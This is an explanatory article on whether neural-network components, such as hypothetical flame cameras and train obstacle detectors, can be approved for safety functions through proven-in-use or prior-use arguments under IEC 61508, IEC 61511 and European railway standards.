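# Proven-in-use and prior-use arguments for machine-learning components

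## What is an operating-history argument, and why want one for machine learning?

An operating-history argument is a case for giving a component a safety task based on how it, or other copies of it, behaved in past service. The process and railway industries have long accepted such arguments for some of their equipment. A component accepted this way is called "proven in use" in the railway standards and in IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic and programmable systems. The term in IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries and chemical works, is "prior use", which refers to a plant user's own documented judgement that a device suits a safety system. Both rely on an operating record, which documents how long the component ran, under what conditions, in which versions and with what failures.

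The reasoning is that the component has worked and the new use is like the old one, so the component will work again. Some engineers have proposed using the same argument for learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These components lack much of the paperwork that safety approval is normally based on, and a good service record might make up for it.

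### Safety functions, demands and integrity levels

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. In two hypothetical examples, a trained neural network triggers such a function. The first is a camera that watches a pump hall in a chemical plant for flames. Its maker trained the network on labelled images of fires and of things that resemble fires, such as welding arcs and low sun on wet steel. When the network reports a flame, a controller closes the fuel valves and starts the water spray. The second is a detector on the front of a train that looks for people, vehicles and fallen trees on the track and triggers the brakes when it finds one. The camera views one scene for years and may never see a real fire, while the train detector passes through new scenery every minute and meets obstacles far more often than the camera meets fires.

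A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, such as a fire in a pump hall or a car stuck on a level crossing. If demands come at most about once a year, engineers express reliability as the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If demands are more frequent or the function must work continuously, they use the average number of dangerous failures per hour. Each scale is divided into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

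| SIL | PFD (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs explains the PFD column to its customers as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 and at most one in 10,000 for SIL 4. Suppose fires break out in the pump hall once in five years and the protection has a PFD of 0.01, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The protection then fails to respond to a fire once in 500 years on average. On the hourly scale, the weakest performance within SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. These targets apply to the whole chain from sensor through controller to valve or brake, so the learned component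 can use only part of the allowance.

### What the argument takes for granted

The short version of the argument leaves out most of the conditions it depends on. Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, derived the missing conditions in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) from a mathematical model of how hidden faults become apparent. They were writing about conventional hardware and software, but each condition can be interpreted directly for a trained network.

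The operating history has to come from the same component. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component usually counts as a different one once a developer fixes a bug in it, even if the fix is an improvement. The part number on the flame camera's housing is therefore not enough to identify the component, because two cameras from the same production line can carry networks from different training runs. A record that combines their histories does not accurately describe either camera.

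The operating conditions also have to be the same, or at least similar and typical of the intended use. The standard cautionary example is Ariane 5, whose designers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, a rocket in service since 1988, and cut back on testing because of that history. The history was accurate, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and accelerated sideways much harder than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, a number in the old software grew too large for the code to convert, the main and back-up computers both crashed, and the rocket was lost.

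The record must also document enough exposure. Schäbe and Braband ask for all times of use, including periods when a unit was idle or out of service. The required amount rises steeply with the SIL. It also matters whether exposure is counted in hours or in demands. Ten years of flame-camera service without a fire amount to about 88,000 hours but no demands. Such a record gives good evidence about false alarms but almost none about whether the camera would recognise a fire.

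Finally, somebody has to notice and record the failures, and some are harder to notice than others. If the train detector brakes for a plastic bag, the driver, the passengers and the control room all notice, but if it overlooks a person who steps off the track in time, perhaps nobody does. Unrecorded failures therefore tend to be the dangerous ones. For this reason, the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021), guidance from a British industry group, calls for users to run a formal data-gathering system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

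Schäbe and Braband point out that their conditions amount to the requirements for any good statistical sample. An operating record can fail one of them and still look excellent on the rest.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers divide failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and much of the dispute over operating records depends on the difference. The International Electrotechnical Commission (2003) sets out the distinction in IEC 61511. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a seal hardening or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can predict when a given unit will fail, but a large population fails at a steady, measurable rate. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, design or software. Repairing the unit without changing the design usually leaves the cause in place, and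 recreating the triggering conditions can make the failure happen again.

The faults of a trained network are almost all systematic, because learned parameters don't wear out the way the processor running them can. Suppose the maker of the flame camera trained the network without images of hydrogen fires, whose pale flames are almost invisible in daylight. Every copy of that network is then likely to miss hydrogen fires, so adding a second identical camera gives little extra protection.

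The IEC said in 2003 that engineers can calculate a rate for random failures but not for systematic ones, because it is hard to foresee what will trigger a systematic failure. Taken strictly, this would leave little room for calculating any software's failure rate from its service record. Schäbe and Braband disagree, arguing that although the fault may be present unchanged from the first day, the inputs that trigger it arrive more or less at random, so the failures also look random to an outside observer and can have a rate. This holds only under assumptions about how the inputs arrive.

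Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Another occasionally let a counter overflow to zero, which made the software skip its safety checks. Both faults had been there since the machines entered service in 1982, about three years before the first incident. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the keystroke fault. They came to use the same machine differently, so the early years without incidents were weaker evidence about later years than people would have expected.

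Field use is likely to expose large, obvious faults, but rarer ones can stay hidden after many hours, according to *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (2003), an analysis of an off-the-shelf software system with extensive service. In-service data do have one advantage over a failure rate calculated from hardware parts. They include systematic failures as well as hardware ones, according to BIC Magazine's *Selecting instrumentation and controls for safety applications* (2017), because users see the equipment fail whatever the cause.

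### Why bought-in devices got this route

Systematic faults are hard to count, so IEC 61508 relies mainly on how developers work. They write a complete specification, design to it, review the code, test against each requirement and keep the documents. An assessor can then judge from those documents whether the process was rigorous enough for the required SIL.

A plant that buys a pressure transmitter from a catalogue has no such file. When IEC 61511 appeared in 2003, very few sensors and valves on the market had come through an IEC 61508 development process. But plants did have lists of approved instruments, built up over years of ordinary process control, from which they had removed the models that performed badly. Discarding that knowledge in favour of a newer device with better documents and no history would have been a poor way to improve safety. Prior use gave the knowledge a formal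 place. EEMUA's *Prior use*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, states that a user with enough verifiable experience from very similar applications need not comply with the IEC 61508 measures against systematic faults.

The 61508 Association says operating-history arguments attract users who must supply safety information on equipment already installed, users replacing old equipment, and designers of new plants who cannot find an assessed device. It also warns them that the requirements are "very demanding".

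Software raised the same problem in a sharper form. For the UK Health and Safety Executive, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, looked at operating systems, compilers, program libraries and complete industrial controllers that safety engineers buy in and cannot inspect. They describe such software as usually a black box with limited design documents, often with extra functions that could interfere with the safety task. They also give a reason why long use should count in its favour. Users report faults, developers correct them, and the software gets better. Under their model, the mean time to failure (MTTF) after a total usage time *t* has a lower bound:

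MTTF(*t*) ≥ (*e* × *t*) / (*N* × *d*)

Here *N* is the number of faults at first release, *d* is how many times each fault causes a failure before somebody fixes it, and *e* is the constant 2.718. A program with 10 initial faults, each fixed after its first failure, should average at least 272 years between failures once its users have accumulated 1,000 years of operation. The estimate depends on *N*, which nobody knows exactly, and on the product staying stable apart from the fixes. A major release with new functions brings new faults that users have had almost no time to encounter, so reliability drops again.

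### What training leaves out of the file

Even the developer of a learned component lacks the usual file. The camera's maker turned to training because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a flame. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, the root of the problem is that the choice of training data and the loss function take the place of a specification. The loss function is the formula that scores the network's errors during training. Without individual requirements, the developer has nothing to trace through design to test.

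Fixes are also hard to isolate. In conventional safety software, engineers address each risk with a separate measure and check that measure on its own. If the camera's makers add pictures of welding arcs to the training data to reduce false alarms, retraining changes the whole network and may make it slightly worse at detecting small fires, so they cannot test the fix separately. Reviewers can still check the program libraries that run the network, because these are conventional code, but they can tell very little from reading the values of the learned parameters.

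Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, found problems with each of the usual development activities: developers cannot fully state requirements or find the cause of wrong outputs, internal reviews cannot be exhaustive, and there is no standard process for managing quality during training. They then compared five ways around these problems, including proven in use. On their rough scoring of cost and difficulty, where lower is better, proven in use scored 5, the same as direct measurement of the dangerous failure rate, while three or more independently designed networks scored 11. These scores are the two engineers' judgement and were not tested in a trial. Morikawa and Matsubara preferred direct measurement and an assessed training process, because a proven-in-use claim needs a year or more of service and rules out any further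 learning.

The maker of a trained network is thus in much the same position as a plant that has bought a sealed device. Both can observe behaviour but have little design evidence to read. The supplier of a pressure transmitter may have a specification and design documents, but for much of what a network does, no such documents ever existed, so an argument for the network would have to rely more on its record of use. The ISO/IEC report mentions the possibility of extending to AI the statistical assumptions that engineers apply to random hardware failures and to proven-in-use software, and calls this a relatively novel approach.

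### Frozen components and components that keep learning

A frozen component is a learned component whose parameters do not change in service. After the developer trains, tests and releases it, every copy has the same parameters as the one that was tested. An operating record can apply to it just as it can to a particular model of valve.

Other components keep learning in service. A flame camera of this kind would adjust itself to its own pump hall, and after a year no two cameras would be alike. Its record would describe a succession of slightly different components, the latest of which has almost no history. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint warns that continued learning can also overemphasise common data at the expense of rare but critical conditions. A camera in a well-run plant, for example, would process millions of images without a fire. In that report's example classification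 of AI uses, learning during operation is possible only where the AI has no effect on a safety function, and all other learning has to take place offline, during development.

Many products fall in between. The maker of the train detector might collect difficult scenes from its fleet, retrain the network every few months and send it out as an update. Each release is a frozen component with its own starting date and hours of service.

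## What do the process-industry standards require, and where do they exclude AI?

Clause 11.5 of IEC 61511-1 sets the process industry's rules on prior use. A plant may accept a device on prior use for safety functions up to SIL 3. The clause mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a condition on general-purpose controllers at SIL 2. That condition does not cover sensors, so a plant that wanted to use the flame camera would have to judge it on the ordinary requirements for prior use, which are hard for a trained network to meet.

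The clause exists in two main versions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the first edition, from 2003, without changes. The second edition appeared in 2016, and its amended version, IEC (2017), keeps the same sequence of headings but replaces "components and subsystems" with "devices". Ed Marszal has worked since 1994 on ISA 84, the American committee that helps develop the standard, and he goes through the newer text clause by clause in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. His account agrees with the 2003 wording on the points that decide how the clause applies to a learned component, including the item on AI.

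### The choice between IEC 61508 and prior use

Clause 11.5 covers the devices in a safety instrumented system, which is the chain of sensors, controller and valves that carries out a plant's safety functions. For SIL 1 to SIL 3, the plant can either install a device that complies with IEC 61508 part 2 (hardware) and part 3 (software) or show from prior use that a device is suitable. For SIL 4, the device must comply with IEC 61508. Whether it relies on compliance or prior use, the plant must also consider the manufacturer's documents on the hardware and built-in software, and check that the device fits the specification of the safety function.

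The plant makes the prior-use claim. The scope of the 2016 edition, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, excludes manufacturers who want to claim that their devices are suitable for safety instrumented systems, and refers them to IEC 61508. The maker of the flame camera could therefore collect field data from its customers and pass it on, but it could not declare the camera acceptable by prior use for every plant. A plant can pay a supplier or system integrator to do the assessment, but the 61508 Association points out that the plant keeps overall responsibility.

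The 2003 edition gave plants a further reason to choose this route by letting them install fewer devices. It set a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a group of devices can have and still do its job. For sensors the minimum was zero at SIL 1, one at SIL 2 and two at SIL 3, so a SIL 2 function normally needed at least two sensors. A plant could reduce the minimum by one, and so use a single pressure transmitter at SIL 2, if it had selected the hardware based on prior use, users could adjust only process-related settings such as the measuring range, and a password or jumper protected those settings.

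The flame camera would have had more trouble with this rule. The basic figures applied only to devices that mostly fail to the safe state or whose dangerous failures are detected. For any other device, the plant had to add one to the figure. A network that misses a fire gives no sign that it has failed. The rule was also about hardware, and a second copy of the same network adds little protection.

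### What counts as evidence of prior use

Clause 11.5.3 contains the core of the argument. The plant needs "appropriate evidence" that the device is suitable, and the evidence has to include four things:

- a review of how the manufacturer manages its work, controls quality and keeps track of product versions;
- a clear identification of the device, with an adequate specification;
- proof that the device performed well under a similar operational profile and in similar surroundings;
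- the amount of operating experience behind the claim.

The clause sets no minimum number of hours and no level of statistical confidence. A note says only that the level of detail should match the complexity of the device and the failure probability that the safety function requires. A plant that relies on a simple float switch for a SIL 1 function can therefore offer much less evidence than one that relies on a complicated analyser for SIL 3. This flexibility helps engineers with thirty years of experience with one type of valve, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who want to use the device.

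Experience from ordinary process control also counts because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a sensor or valve usually has the same function in safety and non-safety service. For example, a pressure transmitter measures pressure in both, so years of good readings in a control loop are evidence about how it will behave in a shutdown system.

Most plants would document this experience through the list of approved equipment. The standard requires a plant that uses such a list to update and monitor it regularly, add a device only after enough operating experience, remove devices that perform badly, and record the process application where relevant. The application can make a large difference. In Marszal's example, an instrument's good performance in clean, purchased natural gas is little evidence of how it will perform in dirty refinery gas.

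The 61508 Association asks for more specific documents, including records of hours in use and the revision history of the device's firmware (the manufacturer's built-in software). For a learned component, that history would have to include every change to the trained parameters.

### Three classes of programmable device

A device without software needs only the evidence in 11.5.3. For programmable devices, the standard adds requirements that depend on how freely the plant's engineers can program the device.

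| Class | What the plant can change | Prior use allowed for | Main additions to 11.5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program language (11.5.4) | Settings only | SIL 1 to 3 | Review of settings and functions; formal assessment and safety manual at SIL 3 |
| Limited variability language (11.5.5) | The application program, in a restricted language | SIL 1 and 2 | Protection against known failure modes; formal assessment and safety manual at SIL 2 |
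| Full variability language (11.5.6) | The application program, in a general-purpose language | None | Compliance with IEC 61508 |

The typical fixed-program device is a smart pressure transmitter. The plant cannot read or edit its software, but some models have hundreds of adjustable parameters, according to the Kenexis podcast. The 2003 text requires the plant to identify unused functions and establish that they are unlikely to interfere with the safety function. The newer edition requires it to consider every setting that could affect safety and confirm that the factory defaults are appropriate. Both versions also require the plant to compare the record with the planned use on four points: the input and output signals, the modes of use, the functions and configurations, and the application and surroundings.

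At SIL 3 the plant also needs a formal assessment showing that the device can perform the required functions and that "previous use has shown" a low enough probability of a dangerous failure. That probability must cover both random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware or software. The assessment must also show that the manufacturer applied appropriate hardware and software standards, and that the device has been used or tested in representative configurations. The device must also have a safety manual that gives the limits on operation, maintenance and fault detection.

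Plants use limited variability languages to program their own devices, mainly the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run most industrial equipment. In a safety instrumented system, such a controller is the "logic solver", which reads the sensors and determines whether to trip the valves. IEC (2016) defines these languages as having capabilities limited to their application, and describes how process engineers use them to combine ready-made library functions. Ladder logic, which resembles a relay wiring diagram, is the classic example.

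A plant that wants to use an ordinary PLC for SIL 1 or SIL 2 has to understand the ways in which it can fail dangerously and build in protection against them. Marszal describes three measures that almost every such PLC needs:

- The program sends a pulse to an external timer on every cycle. If the processor hangs, the pulses stop and the timer cuts power to the field devices, which brings the plant to a safe state.
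- The plant wires each sensor to two separate inputs, and the program trips the plant if they disagree.
- The plant wires each output back to an input, so the program can check that a valve signal really switched off.

These are good defences against a frozen processor or a stuck circuit, but they would do little about a wrong answer from a trained network. A network that classified a fire as sunlight would still run on time, read matching inputs and switch its outputs as programmed.

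Full variability languages are general-purpose programming languages, such as C++. If engineers write the safety application in one, the plant cannot accept the logic solver on the basis of prior use at any SIL.

### How far the AI exclusion reaches

The item on AI is in clause 11.5.5.6, which describes the formal assessment of a logic solver for SIL 2. The assessment includes a list of eleven measures, such as checks that program steps run in the right order, protection against changes to the code, and tests in which engineers deliberately insert faults. Another measure is that "the system does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". Dynamic reconfiguration means that a system rearranges its own functions while running, for example to work around a failed part.

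The wording is strict, but it applies only when a plant relies on prior use to accept a logic solver that it programs in a limited variability language for a SIL 2 safety function. The matching list for SIL 1 has no such item, and a plant cannot accept a PLC on prior use at SIL 3 anyway. Clause 11.5.4, on fixed-program devices such as smart sensors, does not mention AI.

Suppose a chemical plant trains a small neural network to recognise the start of a runaway reaction from temperatures and pressures. If its engineers run the network as a function block in an ordinary PLC, the AI exclusion prevents them from claiming SIL 2 credit from prior use. But most people who deploy neural networks use general-purpose languages on industrial computers. The rule on full variability languages already excludes those programs from prior use at every SIL, with or without AI.

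The exclusion is also part of a route that few plants take. Marszal has carried out the SIL 2 assessment for only two companies. One of them had many platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where replacing the controllers would have cost far more than the assessment. He estimates that 99% of control engineers could not do the required fault insertion because it requires knowledge of the controller's circuit boards. He concludes that SIL 2 by this route is "borderline impossible", and for new systems he recommends buying a certified safety controller.

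It is less clear what the drafters meant by "artificial intelligence". The clause does not define the term, and it lists AI, oddly, among measures for detecting faults during program execution. IEC 61508-3 also pairs AI with dynamic reconfiguration, and its entry is about using AI to correct faults. The drafters of the 2003 text may therefore have had self-repairing software in mind, rather than a frozen network that recognises flames or runaway reactions. However, the ordinary meaning of the words does cover such a network. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains the item with the example of a car that recognises a child behind it, which is the kind of trained pattern recognition that a narrow reading would permit. A plant that relied on the narrow reading would therefore have a weak case.

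### Would the flame camera pass?

The camera looks like a fixed-program device. If the plant can adjust the camera's sensitivity and mask off parts of the picture, but cannot see or change the network, it is in the same position as the owner of a smart transmitter. If the plant could upload its own pictures and retrain the network, the program would no longer be fixed in any useful sense.

The network's position in the system also matters. Suppose the maker sells a second version, in which simple cameras send video to an industrial computer that runs the same network and trips the valves. The computer now acts as a logic solver, and if the maker or plant programmed the application in C++, a prior-use argument is no longer available. The network is just as likely to miss a fire in either version. The standard's requirements differ because they depend on how people program a device, regardless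 of how the device acquired its behaviour.

There is a reasonable argument that the camera can qualify. The standard excludes AI in one clause but not in the neighbouring clause on field devices, so a reader should not add the exclusion there. The evidence in 11.5.3 mostly concerns the maker's management and the device's behaviour, and both kinds can be provided for a trained network. The clause does not require the plant to inspect source code, which plants cannot do for a smart transmitter either. A frozen network can also be identified precisely, since the maker can record a checksum of its parameters. On this reading, the camera at SIL 2 would face fewer formal requirements than an ordinary PLC running ladder logic, because 11.5.4 requires a formal assessment only at SIL 3.

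Several parts of the clause count against it, including the requirement for an adequate specification. The maker can specify performance, such as detecting a petrol fire of a certain size at 30 metres within ten seconds, and that may be adequate for a sensor. But such a specification covers only the fires it mentions, and a network may miss a kind of fire that nobody thought to include, as the earlier hydrogen example showed.

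The rule about non-safety experience is also harder to apply to a flame camera than to a pressure transmitter. A transmitter in a control loop measures pressure constantly, and an operator will soon notice if its readings disagree with those of other instruments. A flame camera also has formally the same function in safety and non-safety service, but its ability to detect fires goes unused when there are none. An approved-equipment list would have a similar weakness, because plants would remove a camera that often gave false alarms much sooner than one that could not detect some fires.

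Unused functions raise another difficulty. Suppose the maker trained one network to recognise flames, smoke and steam leaks, and the plant uses only the flame output. In a conventional instrument, engineers can often trace an unused function and show that it cannot affect the others. In the network, all three outputs depend on many of the same parameters. Training on smoke pictures therefore affected flame detection, and switching off the smoke output does not undo that. The plant might still meet the requirement, because it can test flame detection as a whole and, under the wording, only has to establish that interference is unlikely.

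SIL 3 is much harder because the formal assessment explicitly covers systematic faults. Marszal says that any hint of a systematic failure will probably exclude a fixed-program device, and nearly all of a trained network's faults are systematic. The maker could reduce the doubt with test fires, and the clause accepts testing as a way to show that the device suits the intended conditions. However, the clause requires previous use to show the probability of dangerous failure. Test fires could support that part of the case but could not replace the record of previous use.

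The record would have to be large, because even at the weakest end of SIL 3 a safety function may fail on only one demand in 1,000. If each pump hall has one camera and a fire once in five years, there would be 200 fires a year across 1,000 halls, and it would take five years to reach 1,000 fires. Every plant would have to report whether its camera responded, and the neural network would have to stay unchanged throughout.

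The maker must also have applied appropriate standards. Established standards cover the processor, the housing and the conventional code, but nothing comparable existed for training when the clause was written. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements.

Marszal considers AI "off the table" in the process industries for now, because process plants have well-defined dangerous conditions and so do not need it. He expects the committees to return to the subject within the next decade or so and to set requirements for AI instead of forbidding it. His conclusion is broader than the text he is explaining, which does not mention AI in sensors. His reasoning holds for an overpressured tank, where the safety function compares one number with a limit, but it holds less well for recognising a flame in a picture.

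The standard is better read as leaving prior use open to the camera at SIL 1 and, nominally, at SIL 2. A careful assessor might accept the camera at SIL 1 if plants had recorded enough real fires in similar halls. The lack of a formal assessment at SIL 2 should give little confidence, since the note on complexity still calls for more detailed evidence for a complicated device. At SIL 3, acceptance is very unlikely even without an explicit ban, because the record must cover systematic faults.

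### How "proven in use" differs under IEC 61508

IEC 61508's provisions for operating experience are stricter than those for prior use. Prior use is a plant's judgement that a device suits its own application, whereas proven in use is a claim about the device itself, which a manufacturer can make. That claim has to address dangerous systematic faults at every SIL. Under clause 7.4.10 of part 2, an element qualifies only if its functionality is clearly restricted and specified, and if documents show that such faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. The evidence has to come from a specific configuration, under conditions the same as or sufficiently close to those of the new use. Where the conditions differ, the claimant has to analyse and test the effect of the differences.

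The flame camera's functionality is restricted, because it produces one kind of alarm. Calling it "specified" is open to the same objection as before. A claimant could answer with a performance specification, but an assessor could not learn from it which patterns of light count as a flame.

IEC 61511 refers plants to IEC 61508 for SIL 4 and for full variability languages. Operating experience can still count in those cases, but it has to meet the tests of IEC 61508 instead of the plant's own judgement about prior use. A learned component has limited scope to rely on operating experience this way, and that scope shrinks as the SIL rises.

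IEC 61508 also uses field experience in Route 2H, which is easily confused with proven in use but is a separate option that can help determine how much hardware redundancy a safety function needs. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a chapter of Lundteigen's teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the conditions. The failure rates must come from similar devices in similar environments, with good data collection, and the calculation must allow for uncertainty in those rates, for example with a 90% confidence level. A SIL 2 function with rare demands then needs no redundancy, and a SIL 3 function must tolerate one fault.

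There is no agreed amount of operating experience for Route 2H. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take about 3.4 years to accumulate that many hours. A hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data. A maker of flame cameras could plausibly collect enough hours to show that the lens, processor and power supply rarely fail, but those hours would include too few fires to test the neural network well.

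### Reused software and the entry on AI

Clause 7.4.2.12 of IEC 61508-3 offers three routes for existing software. Route 1S is for software developed in compliance with the standard. Route 2S is for software that is proven in use, and it relies on the same clause in part 2 that applies to hardware. Route 3S is an assessment of software whose developers did not follow the standard, and it requires evidence about the design and testing that can make up for this. All three routes also require the claimant to provide a safety manual that tells others how to use the software.

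Route 2S is the natural choice for a frozen network because the first route depends on development records of a kind that training does not produce, and the third requires much of the same information after the fact. The criteria in clause C.2.10.1 of part 7 for judging the service history of software include an unchanged specification, use in different applications, at least a year of service, no safety-related failures, and operating time or demands in proportion to the SIL. Annex D of the same part gives the figures for operating time and demands.

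The explicit entry on AI in IEC 61508 is in Table A.2 of part 3, which grades techniques for software architecture. The standard makes no recommendation for or against AI for fault correction at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. This is weaker than the exclusion in IEC 61511 in one respect, because "not recommended" is not a complete ban. According to Lundteigen, a developer who uses such a technique anyway should justify it. The entry is also about AI that diagnoses and corrects faults in a running system, which is not what a flame-detection network does.

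Lundteigen nevertheless concludes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. Lundteigen bases this on a table in part 3 that lists properties good safety software should have, not on the entry about fault correction, which is in a different table. Trained models fall short on several of these properties because of the gaps in specification and review described earlier, and Lundteigen adds that they may behave unexpectedly if the training data were incomplete.

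These are strong reasons to doubt that a learned component could comply through its development process. They are less decisive against Route 2S, where operating evidence is supposed to compensate for missing evidence about development. A long record can show how predictably a network behaved under the conditions it met, even though it doesn't make the network easier to understand. So the 2010 edition does not generally prohibit trained components in safety functions, but its requirements are very difficult for them to meet. For a plant that needs approval, the effect may be much the same as a prohibition.

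### The next editions

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. In February 2025 the IEC circulated drafts of the third edition for a vote, which closed on 9 May for part 1 and a week later for part 3. It registered the final text of part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The final vote on part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

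The new part 1 clarifies how AI fits within the scope of the standard and treats it as a class of software technology. The summary of changes links this revision to new requirements only on human factors and security, and also mentions references to outside guidance. Part 1 is therefore unlikely to contain a full set of rules for training and testing learned components.

The changes to the rules on operating evidence may matter more. In part 3, the IEC has incorporated a 2016 technical specification on reusing existing software and extended the specification's requirements to the two highest grades of systematic capability. Systematic capability is a measure, from 1 to 4, of confidence that systematic faults will not keep an element from meeting the corresponding SIL. The IEC has also revised the annex on proven in use in part 7, adding explanations and examples. But the IEC's list of changes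 to part 2 includes none to the proven-in-use clause on which Route 2S depends.

Part 3 will also have a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this phrase refers to systems that engineers configure with data, such as a table of alarm limits, not to machine learning. The new edition separates data-driven systems from data configuration, but it is unclear from the summary of changes whether the phrase now includes trained models.

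Publication of the third edition of IEC 61508 will not automatically change what IEC 61511 requires. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 refers specifically to the 2010 versions of IEC 61508, so those remain the reference until the IEC amends or replaces IEC 61511. Marszal says in another Kenexis episode that the next version of IEC 61511 will simplify the software requirements again, but he gives no date.

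## What do the railway rules accept as proof by use?

European railway rules take account of operating history in several places, but none of them allows a component to be approved on its operating record alone. EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, recommends field experience as one kind of evidence among many. Other clauses cover equipment and software that existed before a project began. EU law lets a railway justify a change by comparison with a system already proven in use, and one railway can rely on an assessment carried out for another. Each of these routes could be of some use for the train detector. Comparison looks the most promising, but it relies on the operating history of the system the detector is compared with, so the detector still needs its own evidence.

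EN 50129 and its companion standards are the railway counterpart of IEC 61508. They cover equipment that controls and protects train movements, including on-board equipment up to the interface with the brakes. A detector that sends brake commands as part of a train-control system therefore falls within EN 50129.

### Field experience under EN 50129

The 2003 edition recommended demonstrating high confidence by use. For SIL 3 and 4, it gave figures of a million operating hours and at least two years of experience, which Schäbe and Braband criticised as unexplained. The current edition, which NEN (2018) published unchanged as a Dutch standard, renames the technique "statistical confidence demonstrated by use" and gives one set of figures for every SIL.

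| | 2003 edition, SIL 3 and 4 | 2018 edition, SIL 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 1,000,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Period | At least two years | At least one year |
| Variety | Different equipment | At least 10 systems in different applications |
| Changes | Detailed records, even of minor changes | Unchanged specification; item essentially unchanged |

The hours required for SIL 3 and 4 have thus fallen to a tenth, or 100,000. The 2018 text explains the conditions more fully but still gives no reason for the number. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, so 100,000 hours are too few to measure that rate. EN 50129 also treats protection against systematic faults as unquantifiable. Despite the word "statistical", the figures are better read as the minimum operating record worth considering as evidence.

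The technique plays a modest part in the safety case, the document that sets out why a system is safe enough. NEN's text grades it "recommended" at all four SILs, whereas functional testing and design review are "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique normally has to justify doing so. A note calls field experience optional and recommends it where some earlier evidence is missing. A trained network fits that condition quite well, but the note does not exempt its developer from the other techniques.

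The train detector could reach 100,000 hours quickly, in about 20 months with ten trains running 16 hours a day. Variety would take more planning, since ten identical trains on one line are hard to describe as ten different applications. The maker would also have to stop releasing retrained versions for the whole period, or show that the component had stayed essentially unchanged.

A harder condition concerns what the equipment did during those hours. According to the note, developers of complex components should look at which functions field experience has actually tested. For example, if a self-test routine looks for hardware faults but the hardware never broke down, the operating hours are no evidence that the routine can find a fault. Hours on clear track have the same weakness, as do a flame camera's hours without a fire. The maker could instead count encounters, with separate totals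 for people, vehicles and trees, by day and by night. Some of those totals would probably be very small even after several years.

The claimant also has to document the users, the hours, the procedures for detecting and recording faults, and how it chose the systems in the sample. Documenting that choice makes it harder to leave out a line where the detector performed badly. The note specifies version control "for hardware", so the claimant would have to record the network's version as well.

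Early service can also contribute through safety qualification tests, which the supplier carries out under operational conditions and whose results form part of the safety case. If these tests continue during the first application, the supplier adds the results to an updated safety case. A railway could therefore run the detector under supervision on one line and use the findings in later approvals, but these findings would add to the rest of the safety case and could not replace it.

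### Equipment and software that already exist

The 2018 edition added a clause on pre-existing items, which are items not developed specifically for the current project. It applies to complex items whose makers did not follow EN 50129. An item is complex if a complete and deterministic model of its behaviour is impossible or not fully available. A neural network fits this description in practice, because its maker can calculate the output for any given picture but has no model for predicting in which scenes the network will recognise a person.

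According to the clause, reusing such items for safety is normally inefficient, because demonstrating their safety can be very onerous. It makes exceptions for complete systems developed under another safety standard, provided the supplier closes the gaps, and for equipment that performs only part of a safety function. The second exception is the more likely route for a network bought from a supplier. NEN's text then requires the railway project to know the equipment's functions, interfaces, conditions of use and failure rate, to keep it under configuration control, and to have a strategy for product changes, such as disabling automatic software updates.

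An operating record could help to supply the failure rate. However, the project must also deal with each hazardous way in which the equipment can fail, and it has three options:

- show that the failure cannot credibly happen because of the equipment's internal structure or physical properties;
- provide a complete safety demonstration at the required SIL;
- have something outside the equipment catch the failure and bring about a safe state in time.

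The detector's main hazardous failure is missing an obstacle. Nothing in a network's structure rules that out, and the maker was trying to avoid a complete safety demonstration, so the remaining option is external protection. A radar could detect some obstacles that the network misses, such as a car on a level crossing, and so reduce what the network has to guarantee. But if the radar could detect every obstacle that the network missed, the railway would have little need for the network. Service history is not one of the three options, although it could form part of a complete demonstration.

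Railway software has its own standard, EN 50716, which in November 2023 replaced both EN 50128 for signalling software and a separate standard for software on rolling stock. Its scope, as reproduced by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST, 2024), allows pre-existing software that meets specific requirements in two clauses. The scope does not include a number of operating hours that would qualify software for this permission.

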